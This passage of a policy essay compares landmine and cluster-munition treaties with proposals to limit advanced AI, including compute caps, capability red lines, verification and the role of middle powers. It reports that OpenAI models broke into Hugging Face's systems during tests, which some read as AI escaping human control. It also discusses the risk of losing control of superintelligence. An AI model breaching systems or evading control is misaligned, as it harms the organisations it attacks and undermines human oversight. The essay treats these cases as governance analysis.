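Two of Keck and Sikkink's conditions fit the Hugging Face breach better than they fit most mine injuries. The causal chain is short, because OpenAI's models broke in. The responsible party is also known, because OpenAI admitted it, whereas a Cambodian farmer seldom knew whose mine he had stepped on. But no person was injured, and the company that was the victim detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. The chatbot deaths did leave grieving parents, but campaigners can't simply use those cases instead,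 because the cause of the deaths is disputed.

Even a well-documented breach is far less severe than the catastrophe that campaigners fear. They see an early case of AI escaping human control, while a skeptic can see a security failure that people noticed, stopped and disclosed. The facts fit both readings, and people choose between them mostly based on what they expect from the next few generations of models.

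Incident counts are also inconclusive. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, but many more people used AI in 2025 and reporters paid more attention to it. Schwab and colleagues treat the figures only as a sign of an upward trend.

AI campaigners also have much less control over the evidence. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, argues that NGOs broke governments' monopoly on military data by publishing their own technical assessments. James Cobey did this in Cambodia with only hospital logbooks. The records of what an AI agent did are on a company's computers, and much of what the public knows about the 2026 breaches comes from the companies whose models caused them.

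Outside evaluators might change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his company has begun working with evaluators who have access like that of employees. They can see far more than a campaigner can, but they have this access because the company chose to grant it.

### Does there have to be a disaster first?

Many scholars doubt that warnings alone will be enough. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. The taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of 1914–18. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that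 rapid progress on global rules for AI may be feasible only after a crisis.

If people who fear an irreversible disaster are right about the danger, the crisis that would persuade governments might also leave nobody able to negotiate. They have to hope that a smaller disaster serves as a warning first, or find a way to act without one.

Governments have sometimes acted early. They banned blinding lasers before anybody had used them in war. Chesterman's own example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer by phasing out certain industrial chemicals. He considers it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But scientists had already measured the damage, and industry could find substitutes for the chemicals.

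Efforts to control nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret and to alert politicians, with limited or ambiguous results. After Hiroshima, great powers seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for such a body, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. So a disaster can make governments willing to discuss radical limits, but they may still fail to agree on any.

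### A limit on computing power

Armies could give up mines without taking anything away from hospitals, schools or farms. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", and the same model may write a business letter, help design a drug and find a security hole in a bank's software. Amodei, a former biologist, went into AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. He calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of those benefits. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's models in use but still delay any benefits that more capable models might bring.

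The simplest limit to define is one on the computing power a developer uses to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent training runs above an agreed number of operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. A figure of 10²⁵ operations often appears in regulatory proposals as a first ceiling, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶.

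A regulator can estimate this number before training begins. A data center that performs 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed reaches 10²⁵ in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in less than 12 days. An inspector who knows how many chips the data center has can therefore estimate what it could train and how soon, almost as easily as they could count the submunitions in a shell.

But a threshold of ten submunitions will still mean the same thing in 20 years, whereas the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit would soon be out of date, so they want a panel of experts to revise it, using broad tests to measure how much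 computing a given level of ability now requires.

A falling limit would also create problems, because each revision would cover more companies, and eventually universities, that had never trained anything near the frontier. And a limit on new training cannot recall models that developers have already published for anyone to download. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), downloadable models from China are closing the gap with the leaders.

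### A list of forbidden capabilities

The alternative is to write down what a model must not be able to do. Chesterman reports that Maas is skeptical of banning AI techniques, since most have both good and bad uses or cause no identifiable harm. Red lines have worked better in the past, but whoever draws them has to specify the harm. One that seems to be gaining support would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Maas would focus on capabilities.

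An AI capability is hard to define. The 1995 laser protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and a similar rule for AI would miss any ability its developer had not planned. Axios, for example, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos "had taught itself" to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. That ability is also useful, because the people who maintain a program have to find its flaws before they can repair them.

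Testing is another difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The tests also come late, since a model has to exist before anyone can examine it.

Superintelligence is the hardest capability to define in advance. If Anyone Builds It's *Article I*, the opening of a draft treaty, states that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The draft therefore also prohibits work that would "materially advance" toward it. This avoids having to identify the threshold, but negotiators would then have to decide which ordinary research counts as an advance. Basu reports that on 29 September President Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official usage. This makes the word less useful, because read literally it would now cover even a spam filter. A treaty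 could define its own terms, so this is a minor problem.

Most existing rules avoid the problem by regulating what people do with AI. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Those jurisdictions' prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as they address its capabilities. Regulators can enforce a prohibition on use only after someone has violated it.

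| Where the line falls | Example | When an inspector can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A training run above 10²⁶ operations | Before and during training | Better methods need less computing |
| Capability | Helping someone build a biological weapon | After training, by testing | Tests miss dangers nobody expected |
| Use | Making sexual images of real people | After someone does it | The harm comes first |
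| Superintelligence | Outperforming people at nearly everything | Perhaps only once it exists | No agreed test |

Combining these may work better than using any one alone. Regulators could use computing power to choose which models to examine, then use capability tests to decide what to do about them. The cluster munition treaty similarly combined a count of submunitions with conditions about what each one does. But its conditions described weapons that engineers already understood.

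### Who would have to prove what?

Mine campaigners asked armies what the weapon was good for, and armies struggled to answer. AI companies could easily answer the same question by pointing to their customers, so a campaign to limit AI has to ask instead whether the next model is safe.

The 2025 statement would put the burden of proof on developers by banning superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. The cluster munition treaty also put the burden on a weapon's owners, but through conditions that an engineer could check. The statement's condition is much vaguer, and the statement doesn't specify who decides when it has been met.

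A skeptic could fairly call this a permanent ban, because even a careful developer might be unable to prove a system safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favor limits, point out that aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of known failures and that advanced AI has no such record. An advocate would answer that developers shouldn't build a system if nobody can show it to be safe. That answer is convincing if the possible harm is human extinction, but much less so if it is a series of costly security breaches.

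Amodei wants to put part of the burden on developers. The law he proposes would let development continue but require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and it would set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over the design of its successors. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, which would leave the decision with the company.

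American policy still leaves the burden mostly on those who want a restriction. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". His later proposals for a law have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

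### Why an outsider's model endangers members

The mine ban made each member's own farmers safer even while other countries kept their mines. Members didn't have to depend on stigma to change the behavior of states outside the treaty, so it could work slowly.

A country that forbids its own companies to train powerful models gets much less protection. An AI agent from abroad can break into its hospitals' computers, and a terrorist abroad can use a foreign model to help design a disease that crosses its border. If a developer anywhere lost control of a superintelligent system, belonging to a treaty would not protect anyone. Schwab and colleagues write that two countries build most of the strongest models while the risks "land globally".

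Stigma would also have to overcome much larger financial interests than it did with anti-personnel mines, which mattered to hardly any investors. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

A campaign to limit general-purpose AI might have more effect on companies than on governments. Amodei writes that people who take jobs at Anthropic often choose it for some responsible practice, and that rival companies become more interested in the practice once candidates tell them so. He has a stake in believing this, because he founded the company on that theory. Still, AI developers, unlike mine manufacturers, depend on a small number of skilled people who can easily find other work.

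Many advocates of a ban therefore start with the leading powers, the reverse of what Canada and Norway did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the United States and China lead a coalition and serve as the only initial members of its governing council, because a small group can respond faster. Members would also act against outsiders. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such a regime needs credible deterrence and that in extreme cases states might have to disrupt AI development by military force. The cluster munition treaty asks its members only to discourage outsiders from using the weapon.

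### Would the leading powers agree?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no country would refuse "if they understand the threat", since superintelligence would kill its makers too. Miotti (2026) takes the same view of countries' interests in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The argument is sound if superintelligence would kill everyone, but governments disagree about whether it would.

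Skeptics usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows down alone loses. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the Chinese company Alibaba as an example. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan in September 2025 to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model to argue that a moratorium can still be in a state's own interest. As a simplified example, suppose a government values the advantage from racing at 10 and counts losing control of AI as a loss of 1,000. Racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of losing control, because 1 percent of 1,000 is 10. A government that puts the added risk at 0.1 percentage points will race, and one that puts it at 10 will want a moratorium. Without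 a casualty record to help them estimate the risk, two governments could reason in the same way and reach opposite decisions.

Countries that signed an AI agreement would also need to check each other's compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements and found that inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying compliance with that convention because it might reveal commercial secrets, and AI companies would raise the same objection.

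Washington and Beijing have taken small steps. In September, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down broader cooperation soon afterward. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on nothing significant, according to the columnist Gideon Rachman in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

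### What could other states use?

Other states could first threaten to close their markets. Companies have often applied strict European rules everywhere because running two systems cost more, which is known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues present both sides of the debate about whether this works for AI. One side says that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork only for Europe. The other says that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be too expensive.

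Restricting market access has a more basic weakness if the aim is to limit capability. A government can refuse to let a company sell a model, but that doesn't stop the company from training the model and using it internally. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Controlling chips would restrict training directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify points in the supply chain where governments could intervene, from the factories that make chips to the customers who buy them. They suggest export controls, a worldwide register of chips, and hardware that caps the amount of computing. Several of these points are outside the two leading powers, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, and South Korea makes much of the memory.

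Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would take a great risk by using that power against Washington, because all three rely on American military protection. The United States could pressure each of them separately and offer a better deal to the first to give way. The Baltic states, which fear Russia, would be unlikely to join an embargo against their main protector. The United States already uses chip controls to hold China back, and Amodei wants it to continue, so these controls currently help one side in the race.

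Data centers give their host countries some influence too. A government can inspect a data center on its territory, refuse it a permit or cut off its power. But Schwab and colleagues note that many of these countries are trying to get more computing capacity, and a company that expected interference could train its models in its home country.

Most current proposals for cooperation among these middle powers aim for less than stopping anyone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match the United States or China, but together they can keep some choice between the two. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring them together. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI will need, so that they keep something to bargain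 with.

Schwab and colleagues summarize the arguments of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that using these countries' laws to restrain frontier developers was always a marginal idea and is now counterproductive. He says that Europe has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that the United States will not accept foreign limits on its companies, and that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI. The survey's findings partly support him. Only 22 percent of the provisions it covers are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. But Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments could close many of these gaps at home, without waiting for an international agreement on forbidden capabilities.

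### The forums that already exist

The UN has not been a promising place for a strict treaty. Chesterman, who worked for its advisory body on AI, writes that governments at its 2024 Summit of the Future had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments, but neither can impose limits. A majority of the Assembly could convene a treaty conference, and its organizers could copy the entry conditions and voting rules that Norway used. Those rules would prevent a veto, but the countries that build the models could still stay away.

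The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't cap what a model can do. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of them was from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia, the regions where countries that had been mined and bombed insisted on strict weapons treaties.

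If a hundred states without frontier developers signed a ban on superintelligence, they would have no projects to shut down, whereas the states that signed the mine ban in 1997 had mines to destroy. The treaty could still stop the technology from spreading to new countries. *The Closing Window* warns that each additional country with advanced AI development makes restraint harder to negotiate, so preventing that spread would help a later agreement between the United States and China. Among the signatories, France and Canada would probably give up the most, since Mistral and Cohere already train general-purpose models there, though below California's computing threshold.
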